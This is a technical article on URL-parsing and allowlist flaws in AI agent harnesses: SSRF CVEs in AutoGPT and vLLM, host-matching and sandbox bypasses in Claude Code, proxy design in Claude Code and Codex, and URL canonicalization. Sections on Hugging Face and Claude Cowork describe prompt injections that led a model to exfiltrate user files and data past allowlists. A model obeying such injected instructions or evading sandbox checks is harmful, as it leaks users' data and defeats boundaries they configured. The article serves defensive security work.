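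The new allowlist had the same weakness as AutoGPT's check. Before any fix, vLLM's published code extracted the host with `urlparse`, compared it with the list, and passed the original string to the HTTP client. For ordinary downloads the client was `requests`, so `urllib3` parsed the string again and could find a different host. The flaw was published as CVE-2026-24779 in January 2026.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) is only roughly right in attributing the difference to one function following RFC 3986 and the other following the WHATWG standard. `urllib3` ends the host at the backslash, as a WHATWG parser would, but then keeps the backslash in encoded form as part of the path instead of reading it as a slash. A developer who picks a parser by the standard it supposedly follows can still end up with a mismatch.

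According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, an attacker could make the server send requests to any machine on its internal network. Under llm-d, these machines include the other copies of vLLM and the service that manages them. The attacker could destabilise the whole system by sending that service false figures, for example about how full a server's cache is. OSV's entry on the earlier flaw also lists as targets databases and internal interfaces without strong logins, which nobody expected outsiders to reach.

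Internal data is harder to read than to reach, because vLLM passes whatever it downloads to a media decoder, and an internal page that isn't an image causes an error there. But an attacker can still learn from error messages and response times which machines and ports exist, and a request that delivers false figures does harm whatever the response. OSV scores the flaw 7.1 and assumes that the attacker has some basic access, such as permission to use the model.

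### The repair that failed on the asynchronous path

vLLM's developers replaced `urlparse` with `parse_url`, the parser in `urllib3`. This looked like the textbook remedy, because the validator now used the same parser as `requests`.

But vLLM has two functions that load media from a URL. The synchronous one waits for the download to finish, while the asynchronous one lets the server do other work in the meantime. The asynchronous function uses a different client, `aiohttp`, which parses URLs with `yarl`. The developers changed the check in both functions, but the code published after this repair still passed the user's original string to both clients. On the asynchronous path, the `urllib3` check therefore approved the hostname before the backslash, and `aiohttp` sent the request to the hostname after the at-sign. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) compares the two readings. `yarl` treats everything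 before the at-sign, including the backslash, as userinfo.

The repair probably created this gap. Before it, the asynchronous function checked addresses with `urlparse` and fetched them with `yarl`, and both take the hostname from after the at-sign. The first advisory lists both functions as affected, but the asynchronous one seems to have handled this particular string consistently until the developers changed its parser.

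| Flaw | Validator and the host it extracted | HTTP client and the host it contacted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, CVE-2025-0454 | `urlparse`: the name after the at-sign | `requests`, using `urllib3`: the name before the backslash | Platform beta 0.4.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-24779 | `urlparse`: the name after the at-sign | `requests`, using `urllib3`: the name before the backslash | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-25960 | `urllib3`: the name before the backslash | `aiohttp`, using `yarl`: the name after the at-sign | 0.17.0 |

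In vLLM's small final fix, `urllib3` still parses the URL and supplies the host for the check, but both clients now receive a string that `urllib3` has rebuilt from the parsed parts. In that string, a slash follows the approved host and the encoded backslash comes after the slash, so `yarl` does not treat a later part of the string as the host. vLLM's documentation shows that the same lines were still in place in version 0.18.1.

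That code compares the host with an allowlist only if the operator has set one, so a default installation still fetches from any host. It also checks only the URL in the user's request. A separate setting controls whether the client may follow redirects.

### Which vLLM versions are affected

The two vLLM advisories disagree on which version fixed the first flaw. OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) both give 0.14.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* gives 0.15.1, and OSV accordingly lists only 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected by the bypass.

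The earlier number, 0.14.1, is almost certainly right. FList's copy of the 0.15.1 release notes lists two security items, both updates to other packages, and neither concerns the media check. GitLab revised its entry in July 2026, months after the second advisory, and kept 0.14.1. Whoever wrote the second advisory most likely named the version they had tested or made a mistake.

Neither advisory lists vLLM 0.14.1 or 0.15.0 as affected, but operators should treat every version before 0.17.0 as vulnerable, because each one either lacks the first repair and has the first flaw, or includes that repair and has the second flaw. Upgrading straight to 0.19.0 would be better because of a further flaw in vLLM's batch runner, described below.

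The severity scores for the bypass are even less consistent. OSV's entry in the Python package list gives it 5.4, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) gives it 7.1. Intruder, a security company that tracks such records, shows a primary score of 9.8, based on the assumption that the attacker needs no account. A team that repairs only "critical" flaws would fix this one immediately if it used Intruder's score, but would not fix it if it used either of OSV's. Whether strangers can submit media URLs to the server is a better guide than the score.

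### Four repairs compared

A developer can remove this kind of disagreement in four main ways. Each entry in the middle columns shows whether the repair would have prevented the flaw.

| Repair | AutoGPT | First vLLM flaw | Second vLLM flaw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one library for both jobs | Yes | Yes | Only with a matching parser on each path | Every path has to stay matched through library updates |
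| Parse once and pass the parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many clients accept only a whole URL |
| Rebuild the string and send only that | Yes, if built from the separate host and port | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | The new string may differ in ways the server notices |
| Refuse characters that parsers treat differently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stops only the disagreements that somebody has listed |

Checking a URL with the same library that fetches it is the easiest repair to explain, and vLLM's history shows how it goes wrong. A program with two clients may have two parsers, depending on the code path. To apply the repair properly, vLLM would have had to check with `yarl` on the asynchronous path and `urllib3` on the synchronous one, or give up one of the clients. With two parsers, the same URL can pass the allowlist on one path and fail it on the other. Giving up a client means rewriting working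 code, and the asynchronous client is there for speed.

Changing parsers also has side effects. After its first repair, vLLM's code contained new checks for a missing scheme or path, apparently because `urllib3` returns `None` where `urlparse` returns an empty string. It also strips a leading slash from the media type when a user sends a file as encoded text, probably another adjustment to the new parser. The validator and the client may also stop using the same parser later, since a client's developers normally treat the choice as an internal matter and may change it in an update without considering validators that depend on it.

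**Parsing once**, as Stenberg and Snyk advise, is the strongest of the four. Docs.rs' *llm-multimodal 1.6.0* documents the first step in a Rust media loader, which parses the text into a URL object and checks the object's host against its allowlist. If the client accepts the same object, nothing has to parse the text again. `aiohttp` accepts a `yarl` object in place of a string, so vLLM could have parsed with `yarl` on that path, checked the host and passed the object on.

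`requests` can't take a URL as separate parts, because it converts whatever it receives to text and parses that. A developer who wants to pass the parts separately has to use a lower-level function that connects to a given host and port. They must then do work that the client used to do, such as checking that the server's security certificate belongs to the right host, and mistakes there can be worse than the original bug. Redirects would still supply new URLs as text that has to be parsed.

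**Rebuilding the string**, vLLM's final choice, works with almost any client. A second parser still reads the URL, so the method depends on the first parser having removed the ambiguity. `urllib3` does this by encoding the backslash and moving it into the path. `urlparse` keeps the userinfo, host and port together in one field, and Python's standard function for reassembling a URL copies that field unchanged, backslash included. If AutoGPT had parsed with `urlparse`, checked the host and sent the reassembled string, it would have sent the attacker's string again. The program has to build the new URL from the separate host and port, and leave out the userinfo.

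Rebuilding a URL can break unusual but legitimate links. Some storage services issue links with a signature computed over the exact path and query, and if rebuilding changes how a character is encoded, the signature may no longer match. Developers should therefore choose the normalization rules that alter the URL least while still making the host unambiguous. They also have to ensure that the original string never reaches the client. In vLLM, the vulnerable and repaired calls differ by a single argument, so a later edit could easily put the old variable back.

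Rejecting any URL that contains a backslash would have stopped all three attacks with one line of code, since each attack relied on a backslash. The check would rarely affect legitimate users, because RFC 3986 doesn't allow a raw backslash anywhere in a URL, and a WHATWG parser records an error when it finds one in a web address. Rejection is even less disruptive for an agent, because the harness can return an error and the model can rewrite the URL correctly.

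AutoGPT's developers chose to rewrite the backslash, which is friendlier than banning it to somebody who pasted a sloppy link. But rewriting requires guessing what the writer meant, and it protects the program only if the client receives the rewritten text. Rewriting and banning both cover only known characters. A ban on backslashes doesn't cover control characters, and no character ban covers scheme confusion or slash confusion, which need no unusual characters. Banning only the backslash may therefore fix nothing beyond the reported string.

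For most agents, combining the last two repairs seems best. The harness refuses any URL containing backslashes, control characters or userinfo, then parses the URL, checks the host, and sends only a string built from the checked parts. The rebuilding will probably neutralise any disputed character discovered later, and the refusal still blocks the known attacks if the rebuilding has a bug. Where the client accepts a parsed object, passing that object is better than rebuilding the string.

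### What a regression test must cover

A regression test for a URL check needs to try the forbidden and permitted hosts in both orders, because changing the validator's parser can change which order is dangerous. In vLLM's first flaw, the forbidden host came before the backslash and the permitted one after the at-sign. Once `urllib3` did the checking, it extracted the forbidden host and rejected the string on both paths. A test that replayed only that string and expected an error would have passed while the server was still vulnerable to a second attack, which reversed the two hosts.

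The test should run the whole fetch against a harmless stand-in for the network and record which host the client tries to contact, because a test that calls only the validator can't detect a disagreement with the client. The test passes if the program refuses the URL or contacts a permitted host. It fails if the client tries to contact any other host, even if the validator behaved as its author intended. The allowlist must contain at least one host during the test, since vLLM skips the comparison when the list is empty.

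Qodo's *Testing URL Validation Security Controls in AutoGPT* reproduces a test file that checks whether the validator rejects four local or private addresses and accepts three ordinary ones. None of the addresses contains a backslash, and the tests don't go on to request any of them. The tests are useful, but they could all pass even if the validator and the fetching code still parsed some URLs differently.

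The hardest requirement is to cover every code path that fetches a URL. vLLM has six functions for fetching media, one synchronous and one asynchronous each for images, audio and video, and they lead to the two loading functions. Testing only the three synchronous functions would have missed CVE-2026-25960. Even testing all six would have missed the batch runner, which processes many requests from a file and has its own download function. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026) reports that this function did not validate URLs at all, so anyone who could write the input file could make the server fetch any web address. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34753 vLLM affected by Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* lists the affected versions as 0.16.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0. The fix proposed in vLLM (2026) used the media loader's parser, sent the normalized URL, controlled redirects and added tests.

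AutoGPT had the same problem. By late 2024 it had a stricter check, but two of its blocks never called it, so an attacker using them did not need a URL that parsers read differently. OSV's *CVE-2025-62616* (2026) describes how the block that sends files to the chat service Discord fetched URLs directly with `aiohttp`, and OSV's *CVE-2025-62615* (2026) describes how the block that reads news feeds did so with `urllib`. Platform beta 0.6.34 fixed both flaws. Under CVSS version 4, each scored 9.3, while Mend.io gives the original parser flaw 8.7.

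To find such paths, an auditor should search the code for every call to an HTTP client and trace each one back to a check, because searching for calls to the validator finds only the paths where somebody remembered to call it. A stricter project can make its automated tests fail whenever code outside one approved module imports an HTTP client, which forces the author of a new block to use the shared function.

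Agreement about the host isn't sufficient either, as three more AutoGPT flaws show:

- The check didn't restrict IPv6 addresses, the longer kind of network address, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-22603*. Platform beta 0.4.2 fixed this.
- The check was open to DNS rebinding. Tenable's *CVE-2025-31490* (2025) gives 0.6.1 as the fixed version.
- The check failed to recognise an internal IPv4 address wrapped inside an IPv6 one. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-56663* gives 0.6.52 as the fixed version.

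None of the four repairs addresses these, because in each case both components can read the host identically. The tests need a fake resolver that returns addresses of each kind, and another that returns a different address on the second lookup. They should also include a permitted page that redirects to a forbidden host, tested with redirects on and off.

Some tests should confirm that good URLs still work. If a fix breaks signed links or files sent as encoded text, users will push to remove it, and somebody may restore the old call. This group should also include a test for AutoGPT's `http://` bug, checking that the program rejects a URL without a host before it attempts a lookup.

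The whole set of tests has to run again whenever the HTTP client or its parser changes version, even if the agent's own code hasn't changed. Automatic updates are common for these packages; vLLM 0.15.1 shipped a new `aiohttp` as a security fix. A test that records the host actually contacted will catch a change in the client's parsing, provided it runs with the versions the developers are about to ship.

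## Matching a host against an allowlist

After the validator and the HTTP client agree on the host, the validator must still decide whether the allowlist covers it. Between December 2025 and June 2026, four flaws in or around this step became public in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or in the sandbox library it uses, and none of them depended on two URL parsers disagreeing.

### Comparing names label by label

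A host name is a series of labels separated by dots, and control over it runs from right to left. Whoever registers `library.example` can create any name that ends in `.library.example`, and nobody else can. The labels at the left-hand end don't show who controls the name, because the owner can choose almost any words for them.

Suppose an agent is allowed to contact `library.example` and its subdomains. The table shows the results of three kinds of test on four hosts. Internet standards reserve the endings `.example` and `.test` for documentation and testing, so none of these hosts exists on the public internet.

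| Host | Same owner? | "Starts with" test | "Ends with" test | Label test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `library.example` | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `docs.library.example` | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `library.example.shop.test` | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `oldlibrary.example` | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

In the label test, the host has labels h₁ to hₙ and the rule has labels r₁ to rₘ, numbered from the right, with both names already in canonical form. A rule for one exact host matches when n = m and hᵢ = rᵢ for every i. A rule for subdomains matches when n > m and hᵢ = rᵢ for i = 1 to m. The third host in the table fails at the first comparison because `test` is not `example`. Many programs get the same result by checking that the host either equals the approved name or ends with a dot followed by that name, though the check is wrong if it omits the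 dot.

Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages for the model, could contact certain trusted domains, such as Python's documentation site, without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, Claude Code checked for these domains with a `startsWith()` function. An attacker could register a domain, create a subdomain that began with a trusted name, and receive requests the user had never approved, including any data the model put in them.

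Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected. The two databases score it 7.1 and 6.5, but on different versions of the CVSS scale. Both classify it as an open redirect, although it didn't involve a redirect from a trusted site, so an auditor searching them for faulty host comparisons could easily miss it.

Whoever writes an allowlist also has to know what a wildcard covers. *Agent approvals & security*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes four patterns. `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A lone `*` matches any public host that no other rule denies.

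In Claude Code, the same rule can have different effects in different tools. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, a WebFetch rule with a wildcard at the end, `example.*`, matches pages the tool fetches but has no effect on shell commands in the sandbox. The sandbox's behaviour is safer because different people can own the same name under different endings.

Even an allowlist entry may have two readings. An IPv6 address contains colons, so if someone adds a port without putting the address in brackets, the last number could be part of the address or the port. Claude Code blocks every reading it can parse when such an entry is in a list of forbidden hosts. In an allowlist, it uses the narrower reading, which includes the port, or drops the entry. As long as Claude Code can parse an ambiguous entry, the agent doesn't get more access than the entry's author intended, and other developers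 could sensibly copy this approach. But if it can't parse an entry in the list of forbidden hosts, that entry blocks nothing, so users should always write the brackets.

### One host name, two lengths

Claude Code can run its model's shell commands inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. Commands in the sandbox reach the network only through a proxy, a program that opens connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy compares the host of each requested connection with the user's allowlist.

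In May 2026 Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, published a way to bypass this comparison. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a host name containing a null byte, which many system routines treat as the end of a string. The proxy's filter checked the end of the full name against a wildcard rule and approved it. The operating system then looked up only the part before the null byte and connected to a different machine.

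The flaw was in how the proxy handled SOCKS5, a protocol in which a client gives the proxy a host and a port instead of a URL. No URL parser was involved, so the fixes that worked for AutoGPT and vLLM would not have helped.

Comparing labels would not have stopped this attack either, because splitting the full name at its dots still leaves the approved domain's labels at the end. The program first has to check that each label contains only permitted characters, which for ordinary host names are letters, digits and hyphens. AutoGPT's developers had added a pattern that checks for this in December 2024. A rule requiring an exact match would also have rejected the name, because it differs from every approved host. This fits Guan's description of the people at risk as those who used a wildcard in their allowlist.

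Guan says the flaw lasted from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until the release of Claude Code 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had added the fix to the sandbox library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. By either account, users who require version 2.1.90 or later have the fix.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about the disclosure. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic published no security advisory, CVE number or release note for a bypass of a boundary that users had configured themselves. A spokesperson replied that the fix was in a public commit that "anyone can view".

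Anthropic seems to be right that it found the flaw first, but this doesn't answer the complaint. A user who has upgraded is safe from new attacks but still doesn't know that credentials may have leaked over the previous five months. To learn this from the commit, the user would have to read the change history of a library they may never have heard of. Automatic updates don't remove the need for an advisory either. Anthropic published one for the prefix flaw even though users with automatic updates already had the fix.

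Guan also told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users wrongly think they have a boundary. That is too strong as a general rule, since the broken filter still stopped any program that didn't use the trick. But users do supervise less when they have a sandbox. In one of its modes, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval, so for a user with a wildcard rule, the flawed filter had replaced human approval.

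### An empty list that restricted nothing

An empty allowlist should block all traffic, but in the first weeks of Claude Code's sandbox it left users with no network sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that the sandbox library did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the user had configured no allowed domains. Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed this, and Claude Code received the fix in version 2.0.55 on 26 November 2025.

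The CVE number covers only the library. Guan, who had also reported this flaw, asked for a second number for Claude Code, but Anthropic declined because the root cause was in the library. This is normal practice, but as a result GitLab lists this flaw under the library's package name, while it lists the prefix flaw under Claude Code's. A team that looked up only Claude Code would not have found this flaw.

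INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the vulnerability a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, or "low". That score is hard to defend, because the control was missing for a team that relied on the sandbox to keep an agent off the network entirely.

Programmers often mistakenly write an allowlist check that runs only if the list has something in it, so the code treats an empty list the same as a missing one. Products also deliberately handle these cases differently. vLLM skips the comparison if the operator has set no list. Codex's proxy allows no external destinations until the user adds a rule. Claude Code now starts with an empty list and, in an ordinary interactive session, asks the user about each new host. An auditor can't tell from the word "allowlist" which of these a program does, but can find out in a minute by emptying the list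 and trying to fetch a page.

The auditor should also run the test with the sandbox broken. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a package the sandbox needs is missing. Anthropic documents this behaviour and offers a setting, `failIfUnavailable`, that makes the program exit instead. The default is a design choice rather than a flaw, but an administrator who doesn't know about it could end up in the same position as the users with the empty list.

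### The right host, but anyone can publish there

In the next case, every component read the host correctly. Claude Code's WebFetch tool had approval to fetch from huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models and other files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every path on the site, including an attacker's repositories. The tool fetched them without a permission prompt, and the user's own tool restrictions did not apply.

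Hugging Face counts certain file requests as downloads. An attacker who got a prompt injection into the model's context could make the model request files from the attacker's repositories in a pattern that encoded private data. The attacker could then recover the data from the download counts, without controlling the server or reading its logs. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 onward and was fixed in 2.1.163.

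In the earlier notation for an exploitable gap, A(u) and B(u) were both huggingface.co, so there was no disagreement to repair. The policy P permitted that host, but it was too coarse because it trusted the whole host when only some of the pages there deserved it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a similar failure in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, since the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The model followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the host was on the allowlist.

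Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a host approves everything that anyone can do there. This is a better description than "trusted site". For each entry, an auditor can ask whether a stranger could open an account on the host and receive files, messages or even a visible count of visits. If so, an injected instruction can send data there. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes about the same problem with github.com, which many coding agents need.

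A developer can narrow such a grant by approving only certain paths or by checking who is making the request. Approving paths works in a tool such as WebFetch, which has the whole URL, but it makes every difference in how programs read a path relevant to security. Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks the requester. It put an additional proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the session token that Cowork itself received, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. This is more precise than a path rule, but Anthropic could build it only because it knows exactly what a legitimate request to its own service looks like. For a host like github.com, a developer would have to write separate rules for reading, uploading, commenting and so on.

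### Redirects and second lookups

The client connects after the validator has approved the host. In between, a redirect can change the host, or a second name lookup can resolve the same host to a different machine.

A redirect supplies a new URL, which the harness has to parse and check as it did the first. The safest way is to turn off automatic redirects in the HTTP client and have the harness follow each one itself, completing the new URL before the check if it is only a path. The harness should stop after a few redirects and not pass on passwords or tokens meant for the first host. If the library can't turn redirects off, it may let the developer run the checks in a function called before each one. Checking only the final URL is too late, because the client has by then contacted every host along the way.

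A second lookup, which DNS rebinding exploits, is harder to notice, since the URL doesn't change at all. To bind the check to the connection, the program has to:

1. check the host name against the allowlist before looking it up, because the lookup itself can carry data in the name to the attacker's name server;
2. look up the name once and check every address that comes back;
3. connect to one of those addresses, without another lookup;
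4. continue to use the original name when it requests the page and checks the server's certificate.

Developers tend to get the last step wrong. If they replace the host in the URL with the numeric address, a normal HTTPS connection fails because the certificate belongs to a name, and they may be tempted to turn off the certificate check. Most HTTP libraries accept a custom resolver or connection function, which avoids the problem. The certificate check in HTTPS also blocks most rebinding by itself, since an internal machine rarely has a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, but plain HTTP lacks this protection.

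Moving all lookups into a proxy leaves only one component that resolves host names. The engineer simedw (2026) describes a sandbox for agents whose firewall drops DNS lookups, so only the proxy can turn a host name into an address. Some clients then need a setting that stops them from attempting a lookup before they contact the proxy. The settings that point programs to the proxy are only a convenience, because the network blocks packets to any other destination.

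The proxy can still look up a name twice. Codex's proxy checks a host's addresses before allowing it, and blocks the request if the lookup fails, times out or returns an address that isn't public. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and says rebinding remains possible, because preventing it completely would require the proxy to connect to the same address it checked, the third step above. It advises users who expect hostile name servers to also restrict traffic at a lower layer.

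A firewall is such a layer, but it checks numeric addresses, not names. If it resolves an allowlist of names to addresses only at startup, the list goes out of date when a site's address changes. OpenAI recommends refreshing the list or using a firewall that follows name lookups. An approved address may also serve many unrelated sites.

The risk from rebinding depends on the allowlist, because the attacker must control how an allowed name resolves. The risk is small for a short list of exact names such as Python's documentation site, whose lookup nobody outside the Python project can easily control. It is larger when a wildcard covers a hosting service that lets customers choose where their subdomains point, and largest when the list contains a lone asterisk, which admits any domain an attacker registers.

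### Where the Claude Code and Codex proxies decide

Both companies make the decision in a proxy on the user's machine. Anthropic's runs outside the sandbox, and the operating system blocks other routes to the network, with some exceptions that users can configure. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Codex's proxy as a separate component, included since version 0.129, that applies the policy to all outbound traffic from sandboxed processes.

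The proxy has a large advantage over a check in each tool because it checks every connection when the client requests it. If the model writes a script that downloads and runs a program, a validator that reads only the command can't predict where that program will connect. The proxy also handles redirects to other hosts without special code, because the client has to request a new connection for each one.

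| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Sandbox off | Commands have no network access; the proxy is off even if the user turns access on |
| Host not on the list | Usually asks the user; strict settings refuse | Refuses unlisted hosts; an approval step may follow |
| Approved name that resolves to the machine itself or to a cloud metadata address | Refuses, since version 2.1.284 | Refuses |
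| Approved name that resolves to a private company address | Connects | Refuses by default |
| Content of encrypted traffic | Not visible by default | Not visible by default |

If a Codex user turns on network access for commands but not the proxy, that access is unrestricted. So someone who sees only that "the network setting" is on can't tell whether any allowlist applies.

Claude Code and Codex differ most in how they handle private addresses. Claude Code connects to an approved company host that resolves to a private address, which is more convenient for developers who work with internal servers. Codex refuses unless the user has made an exception for that address or for local destinations in general. Codex's default protects better against SSRF, so a team with sensitive internal services should probably prefer it.

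Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an approved hostname resolved to, including that of the cloud metadata service. That version added a check that refuses a hostname if all its addresses are local. A hostname with both a local and a public address passes, which is safe only if the proxy then connects to the public one. Claude Code's proxy skips the check when it forwards traffic through a company's proxy, which does the lookup itself. The company's proxy then needs its own rule against internal destinations.

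For an encrypted request, the client tells the proxy which host and port it wants, then exchanges encrypted data with the server through the proxy. The proxy cannot read the path, the query or any data the client uploads, so it could not have distinguished an attacker's repository on Hugging Face from a legitimate one.

The proxy can't verify the host either. Many websites share the servers of a large delivery network. In a technique called domain fronting, a program names an approved site to the proxy, then uses the encrypted request to ask the shared server for a different site. The proxy and the server again read different destinations, here because the program deliberately sends each a different one. This works only where the delivery network permits it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting to get past the allowlist, and Docker calls the weakness inherent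 to this kind of proxy.

A proxy can close the gap by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. This requires every program in the sandbox to trust a certificate issued by the proxy's owner, which some programs reject. It also concentrates every password and token in one place. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting, but uses it to insert credentials that the sandboxed program never sees, not to filter content. A user who wants filtering has to supply another proxy, and Claude Code's allowlist and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy. The user therefore has to rebuild the host comparison too, and could make any of the errors described above. Anthropic reported that in its own incidents, the allowlist proxy it had written itself was "the piece that failed", while the virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes held up.

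Neither proxy filters all of its agent's requests. In Claude Code, the WebFetch and web search tools run outside the sandbox, as do helper programs and any commands the user has excluded. Because the sandbox's allowlist does not limit WebFetch, the proxy would not have blocked attacks that used the prefix flaw or the Hugging Face flaw. Codex's network rules apply to the commands it runs, while a separate setting controls its web search. By default, that search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's policy for its own staff requires this mode when they use Codex. That policy also allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

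Approval is a weak check if people give it too often. Anthropic's usage data showed that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company reports that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. A tired user can accept a host because it begins with a familiar name, just as the `startsWith()` check did. An approval can also cover more than the user expects. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a host that a shell command is trying to contact, the program saves the answer as a WebFetch rule, and the sandbox treats WebFetch rules as part of its own allowlist. The page-fetching tool and every later sandboxed command can then contact that host.

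## Rewriting a URL in one canonical form

Comparing hosts label by label works only if both names are already in canonical form. A harness can rewrite the whole URL in canonical form once, then check and send only that version. vLLM's final repair did this on a small scale.

### The order of the steps

The procedure has five steps, and it protects the agent only if they happen in this order:

1. Parse the string strictly, and refuse it if anything about the scheme, userinfo, host or port is irregular.
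2. Normalize each part, which means applying fixed rules such as lower-case letters in the host.
3. Serialize the parts, which means joining them into a new string, without the userinfo and the fragment.
4. Check the new string against the allowlist and any other rules.
5. Send the new string to the HTTP client, and nothing else.

Developers sometimes check a URL before rewriting it in canonical form. The rewrite can then change an approved host into a different one, and no later step checks the result.

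The earlier condition for an exploitable gap, A(u) ∈ P and B(u) ∉ P, shows what the right order achieves. Let N be the canonicalizer. If the check and the client both receive N(u), the attacker needs

A(N(u)) ∈ P and B(N(u)) ∉ P.

The attacker can still submit any u, but A and B now read only strings that N can produce. Suppose N's output always starts with `http://` or `https://`, followed by a host made of lower-case letters, digits, hyphens and dots (or an IPv6 address in brackets), an optional port, and then a slash. There is very little in such a string that two parsers could read differently. None of the four kinds of odd URL that Snyk listed has this form, because each has a missing scheme, the wrong number of slashes, backslashes, or percent codes in the host.

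When a URL redirects, the harness expands the target into a full URL, which Berners-Lee requires for normalization, and then repeats the procedure. He also says to leave out the fragment when comparing URLs to decide on a network request. An agent that needs the fragment to find a passage in the page can store it separately.

### RFC 3986's rules on one example

Berners-Lee arranges the ways of comparing URLs as a ladder. The lowest rung compares the two strings character by character. The next applies rules that hold for every URL, and the one above it adds rules for a particular scheme, such as the default port for `http`. On the top rung, a web crawler uses observations of how servers behave, such as a redirect from an address to the same address with a final slash. A security check should not use these observations, because an attacker may run the server.

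The rules for all URLs and for `http` together turn `HTTP://Example.COM:80/a/./b/../c/%7Euser` into `http://example.com/a/c/~user`:

| Change | URL afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | `HTTP://Example.COM:80/a/./b/../c/%7Euser` |
| Scheme in lower case | `http://Example.COM:80/a/./b/../c/%7Euser` |
| Host in lower case | `http://example.com:80/a/./b/../c/%7Euser` |
| `%7E` becomes a tilde | `http://example.com:80/a/./b/../c/~user` |
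| The single dot disappears | `http://example.com:80/a/b/../c/~user` |
| The double dot disappears, along with `b` | `http://example.com:80/a/c/~user` |
| The default port disappears | `http://example.com/a/c/~user` |

The scheme and host ignore letter case, so lowering it is safe. The path is case-sensitive, and the normalizer must not touch its letters.

A percent code is a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, and it stands for one byte. `%7E` stands for the tilde, one of what Berners-Lee calls the unreserved characters: letters, digits, hyphen, full stop, underscore and tilde. These never separate parts of a URL, so their encoded and plain forms are equivalent and a normalizer should decode them. Reserved characters, such as the slash and the question mark, can act as separators, so their encoded and plain forms mean different things. PHP's *Add RFC 3986 and WHATWG URL compliant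 API*, the design document for the two parsers in PHP 8.5, gives the example of the path `/foo/bar%2Fbaz`, which has two segments, the second containing a slash. Decoding `%2F` would split the path into three segments, so the normalizer keeps the code and at most capitalizes its hexadecimal digits.

In a path, a single dot means "this level" and a double dot means "one level up". The algorithm for removing them moves the path from an input to an output, one segment at a time:

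| Output | Input | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `/a/./b/../c/~user` | Move `/a` |
| `/a` | `/./b/../c/~user` | Drop the single dot |
| `/a` | `/b/../c/~user` | Move `/b` |
| `/a/b` | `/../c/~user` | Drop the double dot and delete `/b` from the output |
| `/a` | `/c/~user` | Move `/c` |
| `/a/c` | `/~user` | Move `/~user` |
| `/a/c/~user` | (empty) | Stop |

If the algorithm reaches a double dot when the output is already empty, it drops the double dot and continues, so a path can never remove part of the host. fluent-uri, a URL library for Rust, has a setting that reports an error instead. An agent loses little by using this setting, because few legitimate links point above a site's root.

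A program must decode percent codes before it removes dot segments. A dot can be written as a percent code, so a program that removes dot segments first may create a new one when it decodes. The WHATWG parser instead avoids the problem by treating an encoded dot as a dot.

The default port for `http` is 80. The rules for `http` and `https` add a slash when the path is empty and remove a colon with no port number after it.

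A WHATWG parser would make all of these changes except decoding `%7E`, because it never decodes percent codes in the path. It would return `http://example.com/a/c/%7Euser`. According to PHP's design document, a maintainer of the URL Standard reasons that web servers may treat the encoded and plain paths as different resources, and that a standard can't forbid this. PHP's comparison function therefore does not compare a URL from one parser with a URL from the other. A developer has to pick one set of rules and apply it to both the agent's URLs and the stored rules.

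WHATWG's choice is more cautious for an agent because, if the two paths are the same, leaving the code alone means at worst that a legitimate URL fails to match a rule. An agent whose allowlist contains only hosts can leave the whole path and query as the parser returned them, which also keeps most signed links working. Rules that permit only exact URLs need a canonical path as well as a canonical host.

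### Why a second decoding changes the meaning

A percent sign that belongs to the data needs a code of its own, `%25`. The sequence `%2520` therefore stands for the three characters `%20`, not for a space. Consider two files on a server, one named `q1 draft` and the other, by some accident of an earlier upload, named `q1%20draft`:

| Name in the URL | Decoded once | Decoded twice |
|---|---|---|
| `q1%20draft` | `q1 draft` | `q1 draft` |
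| `q1%2520draft` | `q1%20draft` | `q1 draft` |

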